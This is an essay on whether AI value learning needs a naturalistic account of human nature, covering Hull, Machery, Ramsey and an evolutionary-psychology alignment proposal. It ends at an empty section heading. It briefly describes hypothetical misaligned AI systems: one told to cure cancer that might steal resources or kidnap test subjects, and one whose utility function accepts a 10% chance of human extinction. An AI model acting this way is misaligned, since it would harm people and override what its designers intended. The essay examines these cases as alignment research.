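# Can AI learn human values without a reductive account of human nature?

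## What value learning needs from the phrase "human values"

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. Engineers who take this approach build a system that infers what people value from evidence such as choices, statements and ratings, and acts on what it infers, rather than writing the values into the system themselves.

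The main reason to have an AI learn human values is that writing them down goes badly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, an early statement of this plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal stops the system from stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, and a programmer who adds a rule against kidnapping still has to anticipate other harms. Soares compares the problem to identifying cats in a video. Writing a rule that does this is close to hopeless, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples, and perhaps they can do something similar for good and bad outcomes.

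Researchers usually describe the aim of value learning as learning *human* values. Philosophers of biology have argued for some forty years over what human nature is without reaching agreement, and some of them think there is no such thing. Value learning has to deal with this dispute if "human values" means the values that belong to human nature, but perhaps not if it means only the values that various people happen to have.

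### Evidence, method and target

Suppose a household robot should bring its owner coffee in the morning. She can tell it that she wants coffee at eight, score each cup it brings, or silently make her own coffee at eight for a week while it watches. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses much the same example to point out that such demonstrations are an inefficient way to communicate what she wants. Her instruction, scores and behaviour are all evidence. The method is whatever takes the robot from this evidence to an estimate of what she wants, such as the assumption that people mostly do what suits them. The target is the fact that makes the estimate right or wrong, which here is a fact about her. She may like coffee at eight, or she may much prefer it at nine and drink it at eight because her bus leaves at half past eight. In the second case, a robot that has watched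 her from Monday to Friday and wakes her at eight on Sunday has accurate evidence of what she does but is wrong about what she wants.

In the coffee example, it hardly matters if people confuse evidence, method and target, because the owner can complain. It does matter in an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Petersen (2020) retells in *Machines learning values*. An AI system has the goal of realising whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope, but it has not seen what he wrote. It can study Bostrom, guess what he would have written, and revise the guess as it learns more about him. Throughout, the goal stays the same and only the system's beliefs about it change.

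Bostrom adapted a formal version of this from Daniel Dewey, whose proposal the forum wiki entry *Value learning* quotes. A utility function is a rule that scores possible worlds by how good they are. Dewey would give the agent a whole pool of utility functions, with a probability for each in the light of what the agent has observed so far. In Petersen's notation the agent scores a possible world *w* like this:

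Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) · P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Uᵢ(w) is the score that candidate number *i* gives to the world, and ν(Uᵢ) is the statement that this candidate is the correct one. The agent weights each candidate's score by its confidence that the candidate is correct, so a candidate it is 3% confident in gets a weight of 3%. Bostrom calls the scheme wildly intractable as a computation, but it usefully separates the target from the evidence and the method. The evidence and the method go into the probability P. The target goes into ν, which Bostrom calls the value criterion, and a designer has to supply it before any learning starts. "It matches what is in the envelope" is a good value criterion. "It is what humans value" is less clear, because we would still have to say what makes it true of one candidate and false of another. Petersen comments that the scheme pushes much of the problem back a step, into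 specifying the criterion.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data about a person's behaviour is enough on its own to identify her values. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation. They generously assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy π, which is everything she would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how well or badly she turns wants into actions, such that p(R) = π. The learner must infer R from π.

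Any reward function can be paired with some planner that yields the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs that fit perfectly. In the first, a person wants nothing and simply acts this way. In the second, she perfectly pursues a reward for doing exactly what she does. In the third, she has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst action. So a woman who drinks coffee may love it, or she may loathe it and consistently fail to avoid it. An agent that cannot tell which reward function is right also risks a large loss, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

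The paper argues that the absurd pairs can't be ruled out for being contrived. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, the absurd pairs are among the simplest, and a sensible account of the person has a rival of about the same length with her wants reversed. The paper presents this result as semi-formal because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and that term has no settled definition. A learner therefore needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or about how they go wrong, that observation alone cannot provide.

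*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) offers a practical workaround. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, then train a system to infer the reward from the behaviour. This may work well, but only where somebody has already settled what counts as a right answer.

A value learner can use assumptions about how people think and feel without having a theory of human nature. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) traces some of the missing assumptions to the shared human habit of reading other minds. For example, if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, he is probably angry with you, and that is not a good thing. Most people find this too obvious to mention, but a machine has to get it from somewhere. Because this kind of assumption helps the machine interpret evidence, it can be rough, have exceptions,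 and come from a psychology textbook or a pile of novels. Other assumptions on the same list, such as that moral values matter more than tastes or that a person's unconscious prejudices should not count, help determine which of her leanings are her values in the first place. They define what the machine is trying to learn, so getting better at reading faces won't settle them.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

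How much the definition of "human values" matters depends on what the system is for. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a range from narrow to ambitious value learning. A narrow system learns, for example, that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, or that she wants to fix a bug without adding new ones. An ambitious system learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would have wanted.

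Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a system more capable than people can use it to do better for them than they could themselves. To ask whether this is possible even in principle, Shah grants the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including observations of how a person would act in any simulated environment with false memories of her life so far. His companion post, *What is narrow value learning?*, defines the narrow kind as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The difference is one of degree. A system that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns her life goals and helps her reach them is much closer to ambitious. Shah says nearly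 all existing work on learning preferences is at the narrow end.

Narrow value learning can mostly do without any view about human nature, because the target is what a particular person wants from a particular task, and she is there to object when the system gets it wrong. This answer is much less adequate for ambitious value learning. Christiano notes that such a system would have to decide how people should balance their own welfare against that of others, which creatures to care about, and what to do about technologies that nobody has foreseen. People are unsure about these things and contradict themselves, and he doubts that there is a single "what I want" to be found in many such cases. There may also be nobody in a position to correct the system. Soares gives the example of a system trained on real cases of happy people, labelled good, and real cases of pointless suffering, labelled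 bad. The simplest lesson from the data may be that human-shaped things proclaiming their happiness are valuable, and machines that imitate happy people are easy to make. The system would then have drawn the wrong target from correct labels, in a case that the people who chose the labels may never have thought of.

Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* disagreed about whether humans have a true utility function at all. People's choices are often inconsistent, and no utility function fits inconsistent choices. One commenter suggested imagining a ranking of every possible course of action and defining the utility function we want as whichever one favours the best course. Another found this no clearer, since "best" needs a standard and nobody could say what it was. That objection seems right, because the discussion already assumed unlimited data and computing power and still had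 not settled what would make an answer correct.

Published research also mostly leaves open what "human values" means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% do not name any group of people whose values they mean. These figures are rough, but the gap is still clear. The sample grew out of four much-cited papers, so it leans towards one family of methods, and pairs of readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the same problem in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Annotators were asked to consider how helpful, honest and harmless each answer was, and training then reduced their judgements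 to a single reward signal that treated deep moral commitments and passing preferences alike. InstructGPT's developers said, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with any broader notion of human values. Their target was modest and fairly clear, but a more ambitious value learner needs that broader notion.

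### What an analysis of human nature would be

We could look for the broader notion in the study of human beings as a species. A naturalistic analysis (or reductive account) of human nature states what human nature is in biological or psychological terms alone. Many people tacitly take their model from chemistry, where having the atomic number 79 makes something gold and also explains why gold is yellow. An essentialist notion of human nature similarly looks for a set of properties that are separately necessary and jointly sufficient for being human.

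The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* explains why evolutionary biology casts doubt on that idea. Species evolve because their members vary, so a trait that everyone has today may not be universal later. Some people lack legs, an inner organ or the capacity for language, and they are as human as anyone. An organism belongs to the species by descent, which roughly means having human parents, and you can infer almost nothing from descent about what members of the species are like or what they care about.

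Most philosophers who still defend a naturalistic analysis have therefore stopped asking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Lewens (2024), in *Why Human Nature Matters and The Quest for Human Nature*, a joint review of books by Matteo Mameli and Marco Nathan, sorts the great majority of recent work into two groups. One offers positive analyses, which identify human nature with some set of biologically or psychologically important properties, processes or patterns. Edouard Machery says it is the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Cecilia Heyes includes some of what people learn from one another, but counts only the mechanisms underlying typical behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Grant Ramsey uses "human nature" for the whole collection of patterns in how human lives develop, without sorting traits into those that belong to it and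 those that don't.

The other group is sceptical, also on naturalistic grounds. Beginning with David Hull in 1986, its members have argued that a modern understanding of evolution and development leaves no room for a human nature. Some say that nobody can draw the distinctions the positive accounts rely on, such as the one between nature and culture, and some say that the idea misleads the scientists who use it. Lewens has himself written in support of scepticism, and he ends the review by saying that it has not quite been defeated yet, so he is classifying a debate he takes part in. His classification is still fair, and he acknowledges that some work doesn't fit it. His main exceptions are Nathan and Mameli, who find fault with many of the positive analyses but keep the concept.

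### The problem as an argument

Reading the two literatures together raises a worry. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that different people hold for different reasons, not any one author's argument.

1. A value learner needs a fixed fact about what counts as a human value.
2. What makes a value human is its place in human nature.
3. That place is a fixed fact only if human nature has a naturalistic analysis.
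4. No naturalistic analysis of human nature succeeds.

Therefore a value learner has no target.

The argument is valid. Suppose the learner has a target. By (1), there is then a fixed fact about what counts as a human value. By (2), that fact concerns the value's place in human nature, so that place is also fixed. By (3), human nature then has a successful naturalistic analysis, which contradicts (4). The premises therefore imply that the learner has no target, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

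Premise (1) is about ambitious learners, not a scheduling assistant that needs only a fact about one person's week. The word "fixed" also doesn't mean that values must stay the same over time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to the whole idea of a stable target. He separates deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want, and adds that what they want changes over time, partly because AI systems change it. He may well be right about the change, but a changing target can still be definite. If Bostrom rewrote his letter every year, "whatever the letter now says" would still be a definite instruction, and a system could follow it by checking again each year. It would be a worse problem if the system could influence what he wrote, though a better theory of human nature would do little to solve it.

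Some people in alignment believe something like premise (2). *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) argues that the values AI aligns to must ultimately rest on a foundation "related to our nature as a species". It proposes five foundational values and grounds them in human survival.

Premise (3) assumes that if nobody can say in scientific terms what human nature is, there is no fact for an estimate to match. This assumption is substantive, because not every account of human nature is meant to be scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the view of a detached scientist with that of a participant in human life, and gives Kant as the clearest example of a philosopher interested in rational beings, who need not all belong to one species.

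Premise (4), the sceptics' claim, goes further than the case against the essentialist notion of human nature. Machery, Heyes and Ramsey don't look for necessary and sufficient conditions, so the sceptics need to refute each of their proposals separately.

There are four responses to the argument. The first is to deny (4) and argue that an analysis such as Machery's succeeds, which would let a designer take evolved human values as the target. The second is to deny (3) and argue that people can use the concept of human nature, correctly or incorrectly, without having analysed it. The third is to deny (2) and argue that a value is human simply because some human being holds it, so a learner has to learn the values of particular people accurately, not those of the species. The fourth is to accept the conclusion and say that there are no human values for an ambitious learner to find.

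## Human nature as the traits most people have through evolution

Premise (4), the claim that no naturalistic analysis of human nature succeeds, owes much of its support to "On Human Nature", a 1986 article by the philosopher of biology David Hull. In a review of *Why We Disagree about Human Nature*, a collection of ten chapters edited by Hannon and Lewens (2018), the anthropologist Tim Ingold (2019) observed that the contributors cite Hull's article more often than any other paper. About half of them defend some notion of human nature and half oppose it. They broadly agree that Hull refuted the essentialist notion, but they disagree about which others, if any, survive his argument.

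### Hull's two arguments

Hull's main argument starts from the idea that a species is a line of descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view by contrasting species with chemical elements. If atoms with the right number of protons formed by chance in a universe that had never contained nitrogen, they would still be nitrogen. A species, however, exists at a given time only if it, or a species it descends from, existed immediately before, and an organism belongs to it through its place in that line of descent. Ingold imagines the descendants of today's apes walking and talking a million years from now. They would not be human, however much they resembled us. In an earlier article, Hull allowed that even a creature built by scientists might count as human if it had children with ordinary humans.

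Hull doesn't think a shared set of traits could also make something human. He argues that variation can always arise in a trait that every member of a species has now, and that other species may have the trait too, either from a common ancestor or because they evolved it separately. He concedes that a trait is occasionally both universal in a species and unique to it, but he calls such cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". Even in those cases, descent rather than the trait would make someone human.

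Looking for the essence in the genes does not help, because a widespread trait need not come from one common gene. Different networks of genes can produce the same visible trait. Nor does it help to say that all humans share a normal form, from which people without legs or language deviate. In evolutionary biology, variation is the material of evolution, not interference with what an organism should have become, and no form is the normal one. Hull concludes that no set of traits defines being human, which means that humans have no nature if a nature is a defining set of traits.

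Hull's second argument addresses the natural reply that no single trait is necessary, but anything with enough of the traits on some list is human. Phenetic taxonomy was a school of classification that sorted organisms by measuring many traits and seeing which ones occurred together. Hull says its history shows that this method alone can divide the same organisms into species in indefinitely many ways. A botanist who measures leaves may find one set of clusters while a colleague who measures roots and flowers finds another, and they can't tell from the measurements alone which clusters are the species.

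Hull also had a political doubt. He wished that the people working hard to show that all humans are essentially the same would explain why we must be the same to have human rights. A similar question applies to value learning, since it isn't obvious that people must be alike before a system can learn what they value.

### Machery's two conditions

Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, accepts Hull's case against essences but argues in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008) that it refutes only the essentialist notion of human nature and leaves another intact. Philosophers have proposed many properties as the human essence. Descartes chose language, meaning the ability to produce and understand endlessly many sentences, and others have chosen reason, morality, humour or the knowledge that we will die. Machery suspects that the essentialist notion comes from folk biology, the intuitive picture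 of living things in which each species has its own traits that develop from within and are inherited.

Machery calls his own notion nomological, meaning that it concerns laws or lawlike generalisations. To belong to human nature in this sense, a trait must be one that most humans have because of evolution. Walking on two legs, fear at an unexpected noise and the capacity to speak all qualify. The belief that the son of a god died on a cross in Jerusalem is not common enough to qualify, since by his count only one person in six holds it. He compares a description of human nature to an entry in a bird guide, which describes what birds of a certain kind are typically like.

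The traits that make up human nature in this sense do not define who is human. A father who ignores his children is still fully human, even if investment by both parents is part of human nature. The traits need not be universal, since a child who never hears a language will not learn to speak, and some people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, do not have fear reactions. Nor must they be unique to humans, since many other animals are also frightened by sudden loud noises. The traits can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Machery's later example that dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became varied.

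Machery also doesn't require every trait in human nature to be an adaptation, which is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. A trait may also qualify if it is a by-product of something else, results from limits on how bodies can develop, or became common by chance. He leaves out traits that come in two forms, such as male and female mating psychologies if these differ. He also says there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks a trait that is part of human nature.

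An evolutionary contribution isn't enough to meet the second condition, because evolution contributes in some way to everything people do. Even learning that water is wet requires an evolved sense of touch. Machery therefore asks for an ultimate explanation, one that explains a trait by its own evolutionary history, and he looks for signs that the trait is a modified version of an older one. Human shame, for example, is probably a modification of an emotion that the last common ancestors of humans and great apes had. Other people may well still shape how shame develops in each child. Machery denies only that shame is common *exclusively* because people learn it from one another.

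He answers Hull by pointing out that both of Hull's arguments concern what makes an organism human. The nomological notion uses descent to identify which organisms are human, as Hull did, and describes what most of them are like. Variation within a species does not undermine a claim about most of its members, nor does change over time undermine a claim about the present. According to *What's Left of Human Nature*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, most participants in the later debate start from the position that Hull was right about essences but that the concept of human nature need not depend on them.

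Machery notes that his proposal reverses Aristotle's order of explanation. Aristotle held that many generalisations about humans are true because humans share a nature, whereas Machery holds that humans have a nature in the sense that many such generalisations are true. If someone asks why people jump when a door slams, "because it is human nature" could begin an answer on Aristotle's view. On Machery's view, the evolution of fear explains the jump, and "human nature" is only a label for the fact that most people jump. So a value learner could not infer human values from human nature, because it would have to find out how many people hold each value, and why, before it could count that value as part of human nature.

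### The Canada Dry objection

Machery considers the objection that his nomological notion of human nature does none of what the traditional notion was supposed to do, which was to set humans apart from other animals, explain what makes them human, and determine what a normal human looks like. He names the objection after an old French advertisement for Canada Dry ginger ale, which looked and tasted like alcohol but wasn't. If the objection is right, the notion he defends against Hull is not worth keeping.

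He replies that people have used the notion of human nature for many purposes and that his version still serves some of them. His version implies that humans form a class that matters to biology, because its members share properties through evolution. It also makes it informative to call a particular trait part of human nature. If bias against outsiders is part of human nature, then it is common, has an evolutionary explanation, and isn't due entirely to upbringing. Any of these claims could turn out to be false, so the label has real content.

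That is a fair answer, although the notion remains rather thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the comparison with bird guides is not very helpful, because a guide is mainly used to help amateurs identify birds, whereas Machery's list assumes that we have already identified the humans. It also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's remark that the assertions on such a list are linked only by being about the same organisms. Machery's second condition gives them a little more unity, since every trait on his list must have the same kind of explanation.

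How much the objection matters depends on what we want the notion of human nature for. Machery wants to make sense of sociobiologists' and evolutionary psychologists' interest in human nature, and a list of common, evolved traits is probably enough for that. Value learning needs a test that separates human values from others, and such a test can work even if other animals share those values or a person could lack them and still be human. But a designer who also wants to know which values are healthy or good won't find out from this notion of human nature.

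### What Machery added in 2018

Machery's "Doubling Down on the Nomological Notion of Human Nature", the opening chapter of Hannon and Lewens's collection, keeps the definition and both conditions, which he had defended against Lewens in 2012, but extends what they apply to. Grant Ramsey reports in *Trait bin and trait cluster accounts of human nature* that the chapter adds what people are like at each stage of life, and traits that typical human groups have because of evolution. The first addition is a sensible repair, because a good description of human beings should include what toddlers are like, even though most humans alive at any moment are not toddlers.

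According to R. A. Goodrich, in another review titled *Why We Disagree About Human Nature*, Machery's chapter gives the notion of human nature three functions, which he calls descriptive, explanatory and limitative. The descriptive function is to state lawlike generalisations, such as "humans typically have a pair of lungs", rather than accidental truths, such as "All the men in Haarlem are breathing". The explanatory function, which is the one from 2008, is to rule out explanations of these traits that don't involve evolution. The limitative function is new and concerns how far such traits can change. Machery argues that because they have such a long history, they are "likely to be insensitive to education and cultural factors".

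This last claim does not follow from the two conditions. Speech meets both, yet Machery himself says it does not develop in a child who hears no language. Roughly human body size is also a very old trait, yet Ramsey cites a finding that Dutch men have grown almost 13 percent taller since the middle of the nineteenth century, partly because of changes in diet. Machery writes only that evolved traits are *likely* to resist such influences, so a few exceptions do not refute him. But anyone who claims that a particular value will resist education needs evidence about that value beyond its evolutionary origin.

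Machery also sharpened the second condition. He argues that explaining why a trait is common always means explaining why people have it *rather than* something else. If most people had learned the song "Gangnam Style" when it was popular, the evolution of the larynx and of human musicality would not explain why they had learned it rather than Carly Rae Jepsen's "Call Me Maybe". Only learning would explain that, so knowing the song would not be part of human nature.

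Ramsey doubts that we can be so sure. One song may have spread further than the other because it excited evolved parts of the brain more strongly, and if most Americans know their national anthem, an evolved tendency to conform is surely part of the reason. He admits that such explanations may not be very satisfying, but he sees no way to rule them out in advance. That seems right, but it weakens Machery's proposal only slightly. Machery can agree that we have to investigate why a song or a belief spread before we can say whether evolution explains it, because his proposal requires only that the question have an answer.

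### Three rival analyses

Ramsey mainly objects to any account that divides human traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. He thinks no such division is justified, and he tries to show this with awkward cases. Menopause is a striking product of human evolution, but fewer than half of all humans go through it, so Machery's first condition excludes it. Looking at each stage of life separately helps only a little, since men don't go through it at any stage. Height comes in degrees, and measured finely enough, each person's height is unique. It is hard to say whether the trait is having a height at all or having one within some range.

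Shame raises a similar problem. Our distant ancestors had no honour rolls, so none of them felt ashamed of missing one, as a student today might. The student's feeling has an evolutionary history if we describe it as shame, but probably not if we describe it as shame about school results. Ramsey asks for a principle for choosing between these descriptions, and Machery's two conditions do not provide one.

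Ramsey proposes that we stop sorting traits into bins. He starts with haematite, an iron ore that may be black, grey or pale orange and either dull or shiny. Geologists identify it more reliably by scraping it across unglazed porcelain, where it leaves a streak of a characteristic colour. Hardly any haematite will ever be scraped this way, yet we learn more about the mineral from its streak than from its usual appearance. Ramsey concludes that a thing's nature lies in how it would behave in the various circumstances it could encounter.

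A person's individual nature is the pattern of traits across all the lives she could have led with her genes in the environments that exist. Human nature is the pattern across the possible lives of all humans now living. It includes the fact that adult teeth come in after baby teeth, and that people who were abused as children are more likely to be aggressive towards their own children.

In support, Ramsey looked at the first article in each issue of one volume of *American Psychologist*, up to October 2015. The relevant articles dealt with associations, such as those between childhood bullying and problems in adult life, and not with traits that most people have through evolution. He accepts that the sample may not be representative. The sample also fits Machery's case better than Ramsey suggests. Machery said he wanted a notion that picks out similarities because the social sciences and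 common sense focus so much on differences.

Machery and Ramsey would analyze a mother's concern for her child differently. Machery would count it as part of human nature if most people have such a concern for their children and it has an evolutionary history. Ramsey would ask how the concern varies with her age, her own childhood and everything else in her life. This pattern may be more useful to know about her, and a system that had to predict her choices would benefit from learning it. But it does not separate human values from others, because it also includes a mother's indifference and any other value that some living person could come to hold.

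Karola Stotz and Paul Griffiths move even further from a list of traits. They use "human nature" to mean both what human beings are like, with all their differences between individuals and stages of life, and what makes them that way. They think what makes them that way is the entire system of organism and environment in which a human being develops, including genes, parents, tools and languages. Goodrich quotes their conclusion that culture is not just a part of human nature but that "our nature is culture".

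On this developmental systems account, a mother's concern for her child gets no special status from being ancient, and something she learned at school may be just as much a part of what human beings are like. The nature that explains her values would also change with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, on this account, it could be radically different at two points in time. The account therefore gives little support to the hope that human nature would stay fixed while an AI system learned it.

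Richard Samuels defends a narrower causal view, a kind of essentialism in which human nature is the set of mechanisms that produce the typical regularities in how people think and behave. He does not claim that these mechanisms define who is human. They may include the systems that process vision and memory, the early growth of the nervous system, and the ways children learn from their surroundings. On this view, a mother's concern for her child would be an effect of human nature rather than part of it.

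Machery has objected that if human nature is supposed to describe what we are like, it should not be restricted to mechanisms. This objection is strong for values. The same mechanism for picking up norms may lead a child in one household to become a vegetarian and a child next door to become a keen hunter, so someone who fully understood the mechanism would still have to ask the children what they cared about.

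Machery's account comes closest to what premises (1) and (2) require, because it is the only one of these accounts that gives a value learner a yes-or-no test for whether each value is human. Ramsey's account may well describe people better, though, and Samuels's may explain them better.

### Can anyone draw the distinctions?

The sceptics in Hannon and Lewens's collection think that even a modest notion such as Machery's relies on distinctions that nobody can draw. Sterelny is willing to consider language use and deliberate reasoning about things we cannot perceive as possible features of human nature. But he argues that basic mental skills depend heavily on how communities arrange the settings in which children learn. In his view, which traits we should include also depends on what we want a theory of human nature to do.

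Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown, who also contributed to the collection, want to drop current notions of human nature altogether. They argue that organisms assemble themselves from many interdependent resources rather than following genetic instructions as a builder follows a plan, and that each generation of humans builds much of the environment in which the next grows up. They add that people expect the concept to serve several conflicting functions at once.

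Kronfeldner (2018) distinguishes three functions of the concept of human nature, which are to classify who counts as human, to describe what humans are like, and to explain why they are like that. She also suspects that talk of "nature" survives partly because it lets researchers mark out their own expertise and dismiss certain kinds of causes as irrelevant.

The point about development is well supported, but it is mostly not an objection to Machery's view. He accepts that learning can help build an evolved trait in every child who has it, and he does not divide traits into those that genes produce and those that culture produces. He asks why the trait is common in the species. For example, the capacity for speech can have an evolutionary history even if a child needs company to learn to speak.

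The complaint about conflicting demands is somewhat stronger. Machery gave up the classificatory function, and he never wanted the notion to tell us how people should be. But he added the limitative function in 2018, and a trait can be typical and evolved without being hard to change. He would do better to drop that function than to defend it. Kronfeldner's suspicion also partly applies to him, since he openly says that calling a trait part of human nature rejects explanations by social learning alone. Whether this is objectionable depends on the evidence. For shame, he can point to a probable forerunner in the ancestors we share with apes. Someone who applied the label without such evidence would be dismissing anthropologists' explanations without considering them.

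Machery's proposal therefore survives Hull's arguments and most of those made by later sceptics, and premise (4) is unproven. The proposal's weakest point is the one Ramsey found with the honour roll. Most people today condemn slavery. The evolution of moral feeling may well explain why they condemn anything at all, but the reason they condemn slavery instead of accepting it, as many societies once did, is mostly argument, campaigning and what parents taught their children. Machery's rule puts the value inside human nature if we describe it broadly and outside if we describe it exactly. The choice of description makes little difference for bipedalism, but a system that had to act on people's values would need a way to choose the right one.

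## The proposal to make evolved values the target

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (RogerDearnaley, 2025) suggests something close to building a machine around Machery's account of human nature, though Machery never suggested this himself. RogerDearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, England, published the proposal on the forum LessWrong in December 2025.

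He defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as social animals. His examples include liking flowers, seashores, temperatures around 75°F (24°C), truth, honesty and a certain amount of freedom. Some of these preferences concern what a person wants for herself and her family, such as all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are evolved compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of this money isn't hers.

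He offers this as a definition of the target and does not claim to know what the target contains. He imagines AI systems that already want to learn human values and ask their makers what the phrase means. The makers would refer them to evolutionary psychology, which studies minds and behaviour as products of evolution, and leave them to work out the details.

The proposal is to target the values that evolution gave us, not to maximise the number of our descendants. The LessWrong topic page *Evolutionary Psychology* illustrates the difference with a man and a woman who meet in a bar. He likes her clear skin and she likes his confident smile. They evolved these preferences because, among their ancestors, clear skin was a sign of fertility and confidence was a sign of someone who could provide for children. But the two use a condom, because neither of them wants a child.

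RogerDearnaley did not always distinguish people's aims from their evolutionary fitness. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (2024), he wrote that the purpose of an agent people build is to maximise its builders' evolutionary fitness, although he also wanted its goals to copy theirs. In *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), he takes the clearly better view that an AI system should serve people's aims and not their fitness, since maximising fitness directly might mean turning people into bacteria so that the same resources could support far more of them.

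### Why aim at evolved preferences?

The proposal assumes that people share some values for a value learner to find. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) defend this assumption by arguing that natural selection has built specialised circuits that respond differently to things that mattered to our ancestors. A parent's concern for her child, for example, would then not depend entirely on the society she grew up in. They are arguing against what they call the Standard Social Science Model, on which the mind consists mostly of general-purpose mechanisms that can learn any content equally well. If that model were right, people might come to want almost anything, and "human values" might mean little more than what various cultures happen to teach.

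A second attraction is that such a target would be hard for an AI system to change. Großmann worried that AI systems will alter what people want. RogerDearnaley raises a similar worry in his earlier series of posts, *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, and concludes that the long-run result would be unpredictable. A persuasive system might change a country's opinions about tax in a year, but it would have much more trouble persuading parents not to care about their children. In the discussion of *Constitutional AI Alignment*, he says that the genetic part of human values currently stabilises the cultural part, but he expects this effect to weaken dramatically if people begin to edit the genes their children inherit. As with speech and height, though, a value is not stable just because it is very old.

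Evolutionary theory may also help a value learner to recognise mistakes. It can't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring wants from behaviour, because natural selection also acts on behaviour. A woman who loathed food but always failed to avoid it would be as well fed as one who enjoyed it, and would leave as many children. We therefore have to assume that people mostly pursue what they want. Evolutionary theory can then suggest where they will go wrong, which is often where their circumstances differ from those in which their preferences evolved.

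Finally, the proposal lets research begin before anyone settles what is morally right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes descriptive evolutionary ethics, which explains the moral attitudes people have, from prescriptive evolutionary ethics and evolutionary metaethics. RogerDearnaley relies only on the descriptive kind. A system would have to find out whether humans evolved to care about fairness, but not whether fairness is really good. He thinks this is a firmer starting point than coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim at what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

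### A partial ordering of outcomes

RogerDearnaley thinks that evolved moral intuitions form only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning that they rank some pairs and leave others unranked. They very clearly rule out an AI system killing all the humans, but they have almost no bearing on the geography of Jupiter's moons. A utility function, by contrast, can compare any two outcomes. He proposes that an aligned system may have any utility function that puts one outcome above another whenever the intuitions do.

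Suppose a system compares four possible futures for a society:

- A: people are free to run their own lives, but their communities are loose.
- B: communities are close, but individuals have less freedom.
- C: a small group takes most of what everyone else produces.
- D: everyone is dead.

Suppose also that evolved intuitions rank A and B above C, because C is unfair, and rank C above D. A and B are then above D too, but the intuitions do not rank A against B. RogerDearnaley himself says that societies can differ in how they balance individual rights and group cohesion while remaining compatible with human values.

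| Ranking, best to worst | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Passes | Keeps every ranking the intuitions make |
| B, A, C, D | Passes | Differs only on A and B, which are unranked |
| A, C, B, D | Fails | Puts the unfair society above the close-knit one |
| D, A, B, C | Fails | Puts everyone's death above everything else |

Of the 24 ways to order four outcomes without ties, only the first two in the table pass. A function that gives A and B the same score also passes, but unranked outcomes need not be equally good. If A and B were equally good, then A with one extra public holiday would have to be better than B. If they are unranked, A with the extra holiday may still be unranked against B, and a system that still prefers B is then doing nothing wrong.

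This tolerance is useful because a designer doesn't have to declare either freedom or cohesion the human answer. But a system that has to act will need to choose between them. RogerDearnaley compares the remaining leeway to having plenty of good design choices left, but this choice has divided societies for centuries. Dewey's formula doesn't settle the choice either. If the value criterion is "compatible with evolved intuitions", many candidates in the pool are correct at once. The formula adds up their scores, so whether one option beats another depends on which candidates the designer put in the pool and how large their scores are.

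Compatibility also places no limit on risk. Consider two utility functions that both rank the futures A, B, C, D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Second function | 10 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 0 |

Suppose the society is in C, and a plan offers a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D. The plan's expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on either function. A system with the first function would carry out the plan, because 9 is more than 3, while a system with the second would leave things as they are. Both systems pass the test, even though the first would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone.

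RogerDearnaley would reject that plan. He calls extinction almost as bad as possible, and in *Constitutional AI Alignment* he wants an AI system to refuse even a very small avoidable risk of it. The natural fix is to have the partial ordering rank gambles as well as outcomes. But he also says there that human intuition sometimes struggles with calculations about very large harms, so it may be a poor guide to these gambles.

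### Comparison with Machery's two conditions

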